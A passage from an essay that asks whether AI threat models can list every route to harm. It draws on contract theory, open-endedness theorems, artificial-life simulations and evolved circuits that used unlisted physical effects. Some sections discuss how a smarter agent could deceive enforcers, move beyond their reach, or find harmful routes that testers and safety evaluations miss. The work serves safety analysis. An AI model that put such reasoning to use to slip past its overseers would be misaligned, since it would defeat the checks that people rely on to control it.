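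Kauffman and Roli go much further and claim that no mathematics based on set theory can predict evolution. An axiom of set theory makes two sets equal if they have the same members. Since nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver or of an engine block, they argue, nobody can prove that the two sets of uses are the same. But the axiom only defines equality, and doesn't require anyone to list the members. Mathematicians reason about sets that no program can list, such as the set of programs that never stop. The two sets of uses are also easy to tell apart, because an engine block will hold a boat at anchor and a screwdriver won't.

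*Stuart Kauffman's metaphysics of the adjacent possible*, a published critique, objects to the philosophy behind Kauffman's argument. The "adjacent possible" is his name for whatever is one step away from what already exists. According to the critique, his theory depends partly on modal realism, the view that possibilities are real even when nothing makes them happen. This objection threatens Kauffman's claim that physics cannot account for life more than it threatens his claim that possibilities cannot be listed.

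*Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, a business paper Kauffman co-wrote, makes the point more cautiously, saying that economic activity keeps creating possibilities that people cannot "meaningfully" list, let alone compare. The word "meaningfully" makes the claim much easier to defend, because people can print sentences describing the possibilities without being able to pick out the ones that matter.

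### A catalogue of household objects

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tried to catalogue the uses of ordinary objects for *CreativityBench*, a test of whether language models can find unusual uses for things. They had GPT-5.2 divide 3,816 household objects into 26,238 parts, describe each part's properties, and record what people could do with it. The catalogue lists 157,427 uses, about 41 per object. Some uses depend on an object's condition. A vacuum-cleaner bag, for example, can store things when empty and serve as a cushion when full.

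The catalogue leaves out a great deal, partly because of its format. Each entry concerns one part of one object, with notes on the conditions it needs and what it can act on. The format has no natural place for a tool that combines several objects, such as Kauffman's fishing spear. The objects in the catalogue form about 7.3 million pairs and 9 billion groups of three. The format also doesn't suit uses that depend on an arrangement between people, such as renting out the spear. All the objects come from eight kinds of household scene, so the catalogue doesn't cover what someone could do with the same things in a laboratory or a prison.

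The catalogue also depends on GPT-5.2's judgement of what works. Qian and colleagues did not test the uses on real objects. Ten people reviewed the intended solutions to 100 of the puzzles made from the catalogue and rated their feasibility 3.8 out of 5 on average. When the same people tried to solve the puzzles, they chose the intended object 45% of the time and the intended part of it only 15% of the time. Qian and colleagues attribute this mainly to the effort of keeping track of long written descriptions. The result still suggests that people relying on a catalogue won't necessarily think of a use it lists.

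The catalogue can still be a good test, because a test needs only a good sample of uses. A threat model has to be more complete, since an agent may be able to cause harm through a single route the model misses.

### Contracts that do without a list

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that people can write the best possible contract without listing every future event in advance. If the parties can foresee what they might gain or lose, and how likely each result is, they can leave the description of events until later. Maskin and Tirole were replying to economists who explained the gaps in contracts by saying that nobody can describe every future event in advance.

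In a simplified example, a buyer orders a machine that nobody has designed yet. Neither the buyer nor the seller can describe it, but both expect it to cost 40 to make and to be worth either 100 or 60 to the buyer. They agree on a price of 70 if it is worth 100 and 50 if it is worth 60, so that they share the gain equally. Once the machine exists, they describe it and the buyer reports its value.

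The buyer is tempted to report 60 when the machine's true value is 100. The contract prevents this, without describing the machine, by letting the seller challenge the report. A challenged buyer pays a large fine and may then buy the machine for 80, which is worthwhile only if its value is 100. The seller receives the fine if the buyer accepts this offer, but has to pay a fine too if the buyer refuses. The buyer therefore has no reason to lie, and the seller has no reason to challenge an honest report.

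This idea appeals to people worried about AI because it replaces a list of routes with a list of results. Some developers' safety frameworks similarly start from the outcomes they want to prevent. The medieval householder could have used such a contract to buy an air conditioner, by promising payment for a cool house without understanding compressors, and could have checked the result by walking indoors.

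But Maskin and Tirole's result needs several assumptions, and each becomes doubtful when one party is much smarter than the other:

- **The parties can foresee the possible payoffs and their probabilities.** The householder could foresee a cool house, but not an electric shock. People may be able to list broad results, such as deaths or financial losses, but how likely these are depends on routes that they don't know about.
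- **Both parties can see afterwards what has happened.** The buyer in the example knows what the machine is worth. A person who receives a plan or a program from a smarter agent may not, and so can't report its value honestly or challenge a false report. If the air conditioner slowly leaked a poisonous gas, the householder might pay in full.
- **The parties keep to the contract.** They must either be able to commit themselves not to renegotiate it or, under further conditions, be averse to risk. They also need a court that can collect the fines. An agent that could deceive the court, or move beyond its reach, would have an option that the contract doesn't cover.
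- **Both parties reason well about the procedure.** The seller has to trust that the buyer will respond to a challenge in the buyer's own interest. A smarter agent might find a mistake in the procedure, or take advantage of a person who panics when challenged.

The assumptions are most plausible for results that people can measure and reverse if necessary, such as the temperature of a room, and least plausible for disasters, because a fine cannot discourage an agent if nobody would be left to collect it.

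## Formal results on which environments keep producing novelty

An environment might run out of surprises even if nobody can list its possibilities. Researchers call a system *open-ended* if it can keep producing new things forever, and some have tried to prove which systems are open-ended. Much of this work began in artificial life, a field whose researchers simulate evolution and have found it hard to make their simulations as inventive as evolution on Earth.

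### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as aircraft designs or game strategies. After seeing the first t, the observer predicts a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in that prediction, and E its expected value.

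The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that if the observer stopped learning at any point, there would always be something harder to predict further on. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that seeing more of the series always helps the observer predict the rest. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable.

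A television showing random static meets only the learnability condition. The observer learns how often each shade of grey appears, but tomorrow's static is no harder to predict than today's. If somebody keeps switching the television to a randomly chosen channel, each with its own pattern of static, a new channel may surprise the observer, but watching the old channels doesn't help predict the next one, so the series is no longer learnable. A research laboratory's papers can meet both conditions for a student who reads them. Maxwell's equations would surprise a student who knows only Newton's mechanics, and quantum mechanics would surprise them more, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict.

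The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a mouse, an engineering student and a superintelligent alien looking at a series of aircraft designs. The series is open-ended only for the student, because the mouse can't learn from the designs and the alien has nothing left to learn. Yudkowsky's definition in *rich domain* also depends on the observer, but a domain can be rich for an observer who understands too little to learn from it. If someone sent the medieval householder one advanced cooling machine after another, the householder would learn nothing from them, so the series would not be open-ended for the householder, though the domain would certainly be rich. A system may therefore stop being open-ended for its overseers either because they understand everything it does or because they can no longer follow it.

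An observer also has limited time. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions only up to some time horizon. They estimate this horizon at about one month of training for AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world.

### How much knowledge an agent can use

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable strategies without getting better at anything. They ask instead whether an agent can keep improving by learning more.

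They study problems called bandits, after the slot machine. In each round, an agent chooses an action and receives a reward. The average reward for each action depends on something unknown, θ, which the agent can learn about but not change. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs to earn ρ on average:

B_ρ = the minimum of I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A with average reward at least ρ

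Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and A, which measures how strongly the choice of action depends on θ. Zhu and Van Roy measure it in nats, using natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of nine boxes. An agent that opens a box at random earns 1/9 on average, so the bit-equivalent of 1/9 is zero. To earn 1 every time, the agent has to know which box holds the prize, so the bit-equivalent of 1 is log 9, or about 2.2 nats.

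Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T rounds, grows at least in proportion to T. They prove that most standard bandits are not open-ended.

If the number of actions |A| is finite, the average bit-equivalent can't exceed log |A|, because a choice among |A| actions can't carry more information than that. The agent may learn far more than this without being able to use it. Suppose each of two boxes contains an amount between 0 and 1, specified to infinitely many decimal places. Opening one box reveals an infinite amount of information, but the agent only has to decide which box to open, and it can use at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to do so.

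Infinitely many actions are not enough to keep producing novelty either. Suppose they all look equally promising at the start and trying one reveals nothing about the others. We can then number them in the order the agent tries them. After T rounds, the agent has tried at most T actions, so identifying the best of them takes at most log T nats. This limit is 13.8 nats after a million rounds, and another million would raise it by only 0.7.

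An agent can learn more when its actions are related, but the total information it can gain usually still grows more slowly than T. If the rewards depend linearly on d unknown quantities, with bell-shaped noise, that total grows like d log T. A cook trying different oven temperatures has infinitely many actions, but neighbouring temperatures give similar results, so each new trial tends to reveal less. Zhu and Van Roy show that the information in such cases also grows more slowly than T, under standard assumptions about how smoothly the results vary.

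| Environment | Limit on the average bit-equivalent | Limit after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nine actions | log 9 | 2.2 nats |
| A million actions | log 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats |
| Infinitely many unrelated actions | log T | 13.8 nats |
| Rewards that depend on ten unknown quantities* | 5 log(1 + T) + ½ | 69.6 nats |

*With independent quantities, and a variance of 1 for each quantity and for the noise.

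### An environment where more knowledge always pays

Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment, the *insatiable linear bandit*, that passes the test. It is like an endless row of switches, each with a fixed but hidden value. The values come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about 16% are positive. In each round, the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values plus random noise.

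Turning on an unknown switch costs 1 on average. An agent that knows a switch's value can leave it off when the value is negative, so knowing about the switch is worth, on average,

E[max(θ, 0)] = φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083

where φ(1) is the height of the standard bell curve at 1 and Φ(−1) is the share of its area below −1. An agent that knows the first 1,000 switches can earn about 83 per round by turning on the 159 or so that are positive. If it turned on all 1,000 blindly, it would expect to lose 1,000. Learning about another 1,000 switches is worth another 83 per round, and there are always more.

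Earning a large reward in this environment also requires a lot of information. Suppose that the agent turns on x switches on average and that its choice reflects I nats of information about their values. Blind choices would cost x, and Zhu and Van Roy show that the information can make up at most √(2Ix) of this. So

ρ ≤ √(2Ix) − x ≤ I/2

The right-hand side is the best case, reached when x = I/2. A reward of 83 therefore requires at least 166 nats. Knowing which of the first 1,000 switches are positive takes about 440 nats and is enough for that reward.

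An agent can gather information this quickly, but not with standard methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a plausible value for every unknown and then acts as if those values were correct. Here, it would draw positive values for infinitely many untested switches and try to turn them all on. An agent that considers only the first M switches avoids this problem, but can never use more than M log 2 nats. Zhu and Van Roy's agent works in stages, each twice as long as the last, and considers a block of switches roughly proportional in size to the length of the stage. Its average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to T, and they prove that no agent can beat this by more than a constant factor. The designer has to tell the agent how fast to enlarge the block, which Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge may make the method fragile.

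In this environment, as in the one with unrelated actions, an agent can investigate more and more unknowns as the rounds go by. But here it can use all the good switches it has found at once, instead of only the best action in each round. An agent that knows about 1,000 switches can choose among 2^1,000 combinations, compared with only 1,000 possibilities for an agent that knows about 1,000 unrelated actions.

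The limit of log |A| therefore depends heavily on what counts as one action. One press on a 100-key keyboard can carry at most 4.6 nats, but a program of 1,000 keystrokes can carry about 4,600. A short list of permitted moves gives little reassurance if an agent can string them together.

An environment can be open-ended even if its rewards are bounded. In another version of the bandit, the reward always lies between 0 and 1. An agent can keep getting closer to 1, but each time it cuts the remaining gap to a tenth of its size, Zhu and Van Roy's lower bound on the information it needs rises by 4.6 nats. The agent can therefore keep benefiting from learning forever, even though we know it will never earn more than 1.

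These results cover only bandits, where actions don't change the environment. Zhu and Van Roy leave to future work the case where one action changes what the next can do, as when an agent builds a tool or steals a password.

### Finite systems and fixed rules

A finite system that follows fixed rules, with no randomness or outside influence, must eventually repeat itself. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, use this to argue that only a system open to its surroundings can keep producing novelty. They study cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch between two states according to a rule. A row of w cells has 2^w possible patterns, so an undisturbed row must start repeating within 2^w steps. If the row is part of a larger system that keeps changing its rule, it can go longer without repeating.

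The limit is rarely useful in practice. A row of 10 cells repeats within 1,024 steps, but a row of 300 could take up to 2 × 10^90. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* points out that life on Earth is also finite, and that its physics and chemistry have barely changed in four billion years, but that evolution shows no clear sign of running out of new forms.

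Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, study systems with infinitely many states. They call a system strongly open-ended if the complexity of what it produces keeps growing without large falls, using measures of complexity that count random strings as simple. This requirement is meant to exclude cases like a program that prints the whole numbers in order, which never stops producing new ones but which few people would call creative. They prove that a system can be strongly open-ended only if it is undecidable when it will reach states that are well adapted to its environment, meaning that no algorithm can work this out.

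The *Magic* construction is undecidable too. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues do not show that undecidability is enough to keep complexity growing, and their theorem assumes unlimited memory.

### Possibilities missing from the model

The systems in these theorems have rules that are written down at the start. In practice, people often have only a partial description of the system they are watching. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, classifies novelty by how much of that description has to change. The description consists of a model of the system and a meta-model, which is a set of more general concepts for building such models.

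| Kind of novelty | What has to change | Example in a simulation of walking and crawling creatures |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | nothing | a creature with longer limbs |
| Expansive | the model | legs, where creatures had only slithered |
| Transformational | the meta-model | flight, where creatures had only moved on the ground |

People who start with different models can classify the same change differently. If the simulation's designers had already included flight among their concepts, the first flying creature would not be transformational.

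Taylor argues that the usual ingredients of evolution, such as mutation, competition and changing surroundings, explain only exploratory novelty. He seeks to explain expansive and transformational novelty through the materials organisms are made of and the laws that govern them, and suggests two features that matter.

A part may have properties in several physical domains, such as mechanics, chemistry and electricity. Taylor calls such a part a transdomain bridge. A part that evolved because of one property may later be used for another. In his mechanical example, a spring turns a pair of cogwheels. Adding a cam that pushes a rod against a metal sheet on every turn makes the device produce a regular sound. A model that covered only rotation could not represent the sound.

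The other feature is that a combination of parts may do something that none of the parts does alone. For example, amino acids joined in the right order form rhodopsin, a protein that responds to light and makes vision possible. Joining batteries end to end only gives more of the voltage that each already provided, but this can still make something new possible. Two 1.5-volt batteries will light a lamp that needs 3 volts, which one battery can't do.

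Taylor (2021), in *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building*, adds that objects in a simulation usually obey only one class of laws, so they rarely act as transdomain bridges. A simulated cogwheel makes no sound and has no electrical resistance unless a programmer adds these properties. Physical parts have such properties whether or not the designer wants them. Taylor's example is a circuit that evolved into a radio receiver.

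Taylor says that when a new kind of behaviour appears in the physical world, the extra space of possibilities "was always there" in the laws of physics and chemistry. Molecules could respond to light before any animal had eyes, so evolution did not add this possibility to the world. But a biologist whose model left out light would have had to expand the model when eyes appeared. On this view, people fail to list what might happen because their models are incomplete. Kauffman's argument about evolution suggests instead that the possibilities don't exist yet.

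If Taylor is right, better science can in principle fill the gaps in a threat model, though this may take a very long time. Taylor also notes that programmers can expand what a simulated system can do while it runs, for example by giving it access to the internet. Someone who wants to keep a domain narrow has to prevent such changes.

Taylor's classification organises examples, and he describes his suggestions about the two more radical kinds of novelty as tentative. He also differs from Zhu and Van Roy on what is interesting. Their endless row of switches is open-ended by their definition, but it produces only exploratory novelty by his, because a single formula gives the reward for every combination by adding up values. An agent could learn there forever without doing anything its designers could not already describe. Taylor's distinction matters more for a threat model, since the hardest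 routes to list are those that use a property missing from the designers' model.

### Disasters in small environments

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Hughes and colleagues' definition to argue that open-ended AI is hard to certify as safe. An observer may correctly judge a system's current products to be safe, but if later products are increasingly hard to predict, the observer may learn little about them from that judgement. This is a good reason to repeat safety tests as a system changes. But the later products won't necessarily be harmful, since a program could compose endlessly surprising tunes without hurting anyone.

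A long series of surprises also does not show an observer everything that could happen. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be novel and learnable without exploring all the possibilities. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself and kept finding strategies new to human experts. Other researchers later beat reimplementations of it with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

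An environment can also be dangerous without being open-ended. For example, a control panel might have ten buttons, one of which releases a poisonous gas. By Zhu and Van Roy's measure, an agent can learn at most 2.3 nats of useful information about which button to press, but an agent that learns by trying every button will release the gas.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most theories of learning by trial and error ignore this problem. These theories typically require only that an agent's average loss per round shrink towards zero, and one terrible mistake makes little difference to an average over a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without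 a catastrophe.

An agent with no outside information can't tell whether an untried action is wonderful or disastrous. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent ask a mentor what to do, and assume that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They prove that even with this help, in the worst case the agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the mentor would never cause one and the agent has only finitely many actions.

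The prospects improve if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough to learn, in a precise mathematical sense. For such cases, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that lets the agent ask the mentor for help less and less often, while the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. The agent doesn't need a list of disasters, but it can only be about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor doesn't know which button releases the gas, the agent may copy the mentor and press it.

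## Simulated worlds built to keep producing novelty

The theorems about open-endedness cover environments simple enough to analyse on paper. Researchers can simulate more complicated ones and see whether they stop producing anything new. Artificial life researchers have done this since the early 1990s, mainly to find out why their simulations soon stop producing novelty when evolution on Earth has not. They can also remove one ingredient from a simulation and rerun it.

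One of the first such worlds was Thomas Ray's Tierra (1992), where short computer programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. Parasites soon evolved and added to the variety of programs. But according to Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, later innovations mostly drove earlier species extinct, so the population kept changing without becoming much more diverse.

### Measuring whether novelty runs out

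A program can produce new random strings forever, so researchers need a measure that ignores meaningless change. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, treat an innovation as important if it lasts. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose what to count, such as genotypes, which are the creatures' sets of inherited instructions.
2. Give each genotype a counter that rises by one for every time step in which the genotype exists.
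3. At each step, record the number of genotypes present (the diversity) and the average of their counters. If three genotypes have counters at 10, 4 and 1, the diversity is 3 and the average is 5.
4. Run a "neutral shadow" of the simulation, which has the same number of births and deaths at the same times but chooses at random which creatures reproduce and die. A genotype that lasts longer than chance would explain in the shadow is probably useful to its owners.
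5. Add up the counters of the genotypes that have just reached that age, and divide by the diversity. This gives the new activity.

Evolution counts as unbounded if diversity keeps growing and new activity doesn't fall to zero. By this test, Bedau and colleagues found unbounded evolution in the fossil record but not in Echo, a simulation whose agents fight, trade and mate.

Maley then got a very dull program to pass the test. Parasites spread across a grid of 65,536 hosts that never change, and a new parasite can displace its neighbour if its genotype matches the host's at least as well as the neighbour's does. Diversity and new activity rose until Maley stopped the runs with the grid half full. New activity had not overtaken the shadow's by then, so the result relies on extrapolation. Every parasite is a string of 32 zeros and ones, so anyone could list all 4.3 billion possible parasites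 in advance. Maley concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measures.

The result can also depend on a single setting. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish found that a simple ecological model fell into three classes of long-term behaviour, depending on whether mutation was switched off, moderate or frequent. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a simulated world of language-model agents, raises a more general problem. Most definitions require researchers to decide beforehand what to measure, but an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty they didn't anticipate.

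### Four proposed conditions

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, propose that a world can keep evolving new forms only if it meets four conditions:

- Individuals must pass some nontrivial test before they can reproduce. On Earth, they have to build and maintain a working reproductive system.
- New individuals must create new ways of passing the test. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before there were trees.
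- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
- Nothing in the way the program represents individuals may limit how large and complex they can become.

To test the second condition, Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a flat world of coloured pixels. Each creature starts at the centre and has one chance to settle somewhere that matches its colours. If it succeeds, its body stays there permanently and it can have offspring. At first, only the colourful border has suitable places, but every settled body adds colours that later creatures can match.

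Soros and Stanley ran five normal and five control simulations in each of two worlds, for 50,000 reproductions each. In the control runs, creatures couldn't sense each other, so settled bodies created no new opportunities. The population spread and diversified in every normal run and in no control run. The creatures' paths also varied more in the normal runs, with an average variance of 1,273 against 380 in one world and 1,579 against 625 in the other.

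This is good evidence that the second condition matters in Chromaria, but it doesn't test the other three or show that the normal runs would have kept producing novelty indefinitely. In one of the worlds, the normal runs consistently ended with mostly black creatures forming a ring around the middle. Someone who had watched a few runs could have predicted the ring in the next one without being able to list the creatures in it.

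Later experiments suggest that the conditions need more detail. *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) found that the difficulty of the test for reproduction also matters, which is easy to overlook when the test is only implicit. In *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026), creatures could alter their surroundings by releasing a long-lasting chemical. In half of the 20 runs, they spent the energy to release it but released nothing. After 50,000 generations, the creatures were no more complex with the chemical than without it, because their behaviour never came to depend on it. In Chromaria, by contrast, the changes that creatures made to their surroundings determined who could reproduce.

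### Obstacle courses and 25 billion tasks

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training the walkers to cross them. It makes new courses by randomly changing existing ones, discards those that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and keeps the most unusual of the rest. It also tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker with a copy of any that does better.

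The original program described each course by a few numbers, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) instead drew the ground with small neural networks that could grow more complex. They measured progress by counting the courses that a walker eventually crossed, leaving out any that were too easy or too hard when created, judged against every walker up to that point.

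This count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds in the original program. In the enhanced one it was still rising after 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues attribute the original plateau to its limited range of courses, but they also improved the algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. They expect even the enhanced version to run out eventually, because a walker can physically cross only so many kinds of ground.

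Having more tasks doesn't necessarily prevent a plateau. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes training an agent, AdA, in three-dimensional worlds on games whose goals and rules changed from task to task. There were 25 billion possible variants, but Hughes and colleagues consider AdA open-ended for only about a month. They attribute this to both the limited richness of the tasks and the size of AdA's neural network. The plateau may therefore partly reflect what AdA could learn, and a larger agent might have found more in the same worlds.

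### Three recent models

Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, ask when a society's technology can keep growing. They represent the society's technology as one string of zeros and ones and its needs as another. The fit between them, E, is 1 minus the number of single-bit edits that would turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. If the needs have length N and the technology has length T, the society's resources in each generation are

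R = N × E − T × (1 − E)

Suppose the technology is 1011 and the needs are 1001. The two strings differ by one edit out of four bits, so the fit is 3/4. Then R = 3 − 1 = 2, and the society can try two changes to its strings. With 400-bit strings and the same fit, it could try 200 changes. Growth can therefore speed up once it starts, as long as the fit stays good.

Each change adds, removes or flips a bit at random. The society sometimes adopts a change regardless of its effect, and otherwise adopts it only if it improves the fit. Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, for up to 10,000 generations. About 98% of all runs ended because the society ran out of resources. When societies adopted almost all changes regardless of fit, every society collapsed. When 99% of decisions depended on fit, many societies got stuck with strings of about 11 bits, though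 a few escaped and one reached 2,979 bits.

Sustained growth began only past a threshold, which required random changes that kept unsettling the society, selection strong enough to preserve the fit and favour expansion, and growing resources. However, the model assumes that longer needs always offer proportionally more resources, and "open-ended" here means only that the strings keep getting longer.

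*Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* studies networks of 100 on-off switches, each of which follows a random rule about the switches connected to it. Like any finite system with fixed rules, an ordinary network of this kind ends up repeating itself. The paper compares several ways of changing the rules as the network runs, using 1,000 networks at each level of connectivity and a million time steps per run. Its measure of novelty is

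Ω = (1/T²) × Σ dⱼkⱼ

where T is the length of the run, dⱼ is the time spent in the j-th stretch of recurring behaviour, and kⱼ is the length of the cycle that began it. A network stuck in one cycle scores close to zero over a long run, as does one that jumps around at random without settling.

Occasionally changing from one whole set of rules to another worked best in sparse networks whose switches all updated together. This advantage disappeared when the wiring was uneven and the switches updated in random order. In densely connected networks of both kinds, rules that depended on the states of other designated switches gave the best results. Constantly mutating the rules at random did badly.

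The paper describes the successful mechanisms as "undecidability-adjacent", but the experiment doesn't test whether undecidability itself produces novelty, because a long enough calculation could determine which states any finite network can reach. Ω must also eventually fall to zero in such a network, though a million steps is far too few to see this.

In *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026), novelty can come from ever larger combinations of cells. The program fills a grid with cells of different types and treats each group of touching cells as one structure. A formula called a hash function gives every structure an essentially arbitrary score, whatever its size. The program repeatedly picks two occupied cells at random and copies the higher-scoring of their structures over the other, with some errors. With 1,000 types of cell, there are 4 million possible structures of two cells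 and 20 billion of three.

On grids up to about 300 cells wide, the average structure stayed at two or three cells, but new structures kept appearing throughout runs of 20,000 steps. On larger grids, at least half the runs in most conditions ended with one structure covering about 65% of the grid. Large structures have an advantage because the program picks cells rather than structures for each contest, so a structure that occupies 10% of the filled cells takes part in about 19% of contests.

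Horiguchi and Sayama then joined opposite edges of the grid, so that copies no longer lost the parts that extended past an edge. Giant structures appeared in 29 of 30 runs, including runs on the small grids where none had appeared before. The rules of competition had not changed, so the edges had been keeping the structures small.

### What the longer-lasting worlds share

In the worlds that produced novelty longest, new things usually made further new things possible. Settled bodies did this in Chromaria, and POET's walkers and courses did it for each other. These worlds also let individuals or environments become more complex, and filtered out useless changes. The original POET and AdA had a fixed range of tasks, and stalled. Soros and Stanley's experiment is the clearest evidence that one of these features makes a difference, because most of the other comparisons changed several things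 at once.

A software agent that can save programs and use them later has the first two features, since each program may make new ones possible. This is a reason to suspect its domain is rich, but we can't infer from it whether any of the new programs would be dangerous.

### New forms and new harms

None of these measures counts new kinds of harm. Enhanced POET's count rises when a walker crosses a suitable new course, but the walkers can only move along courses. The measures can also miss the events a safety analyst most needs to know about. An agent needs to find a disastrous route only once, but Bedau and colleagues' new activity leaves out anything that disappears quickly, and Ω gives almost no weight to a state that occurs once. A better measure for a threat model would start from a particular harm and track whether new behaviour brings the agent closer to it.

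Wang and colleagues picked 15 courses that POET had solved, from early, middle and late in five runs, and tried to train walkers on them directly with as much computation as POET had used. They also tried starting with flat ground and gradually raising the obstacles. Both methods did much worse than POET on the middle and late courses, because POET's walkers had first learned useful skills on other courses. Similarly, testers who try and fail to reach a harmful outcome directly may miss a route that an agent would find while doing something else.

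Simulations are better at showing that simple rules can produce surprises than at showing that a real domain has none left. The programmer decides what can interact, so a plateau may come from the program rather than from the kind of world it represents, as the edges of Horiguchi and Sayama's grid show. If a simulated office has no way to bribe a guard, an agent can explore it until nothing new happens and never find that route. Maley also points out that simulated creatures usually fill their worlds and use up the available energy quickly, while life on Earth still leaves most of the sunlight that reaches it unused. Even the programmer may not know everything a simulation allows, since some evolved programs have exploited errors in their simulators.

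## Experiments in which circuits and programs used unlisted features

The evolved radio receiver that Taylor mentions comes from a line of work that began in the 1990s, when researchers at the University of Sussex used evolutionary algorithms to design circuits on real hardware. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random designs, scores each one, and makes the next generation by copying and randomly altering those that scored best. It has no built-in knowledge of electronics, so it doesn't reject designs that would look strange to an engineer.

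### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. The target rate was 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz). Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip. Layzell therefore supplied only ten transistors, plugged into a board of electronic switches that a computer could open and close to change how the transistors were connected.

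Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, and early runs that rewarded only oscillation got nowhere. Layzell therefore rewarded any large output, even noise, to give the algorithm something to build on. If the measured frequency was above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

and otherwise it was just a. Here a is the average size (amplitude) of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken over two milliseconds, and k is a constant. The second term is largest when the frequency is exactly on target and stays the same from one reading to the next.

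Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays a voltage as it changes, showed that their output was weak and its frequency kept shifting. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals stayed steady just long enough for the scoring. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. They led to an open switch that let almost no current through, so a very faint signal was enough to affect the circuit. The output voltage of many of these circuits also rose when someone brought a hand close.

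An engineer listing the parts of this circuit would have written down ten transistors. The radio also used the board and its switches, which were there only to connect the transistors, and computers that weren't part of the circuit. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment about real-world chess, the player uses its own circuits to join a wireless network, which would require it to both receive and transmit signals. The radio only received them, so the experiment is a precedent for receiving but not for transmitting.

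Other circuits depended on equipment in the room. In earlier experiments, Layzell found some that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because it had been their path to ground. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which confirmed the explanation.

Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, apparently because of a tiny disturbance in the power supply. When the computer reloaded the same designs, they worked with the iron on or off, but they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuits needed some initial condition, such as a charge, that only one order produced.

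### Thompson's tone discriminator

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a chip made of small cells that a computer can rewire. Each cell normally performs a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other, using only the cells in a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. The circuit had no clock. A signal crosses a cell in less than five nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds to repeat. The circuit therefore had to distinguish intervals at least 20,000 times longer than a signal takes to cross a cell, which many people thought was impossible.

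A string of 1,800 bits specified each design, so there were 2^1800 (about 10^542) possible designs. The algorithm ran for 5,000 generations of 50 designs each over two to three weeks, so it tested at most 250,000 of them. None of the first 50 could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100, the best design worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

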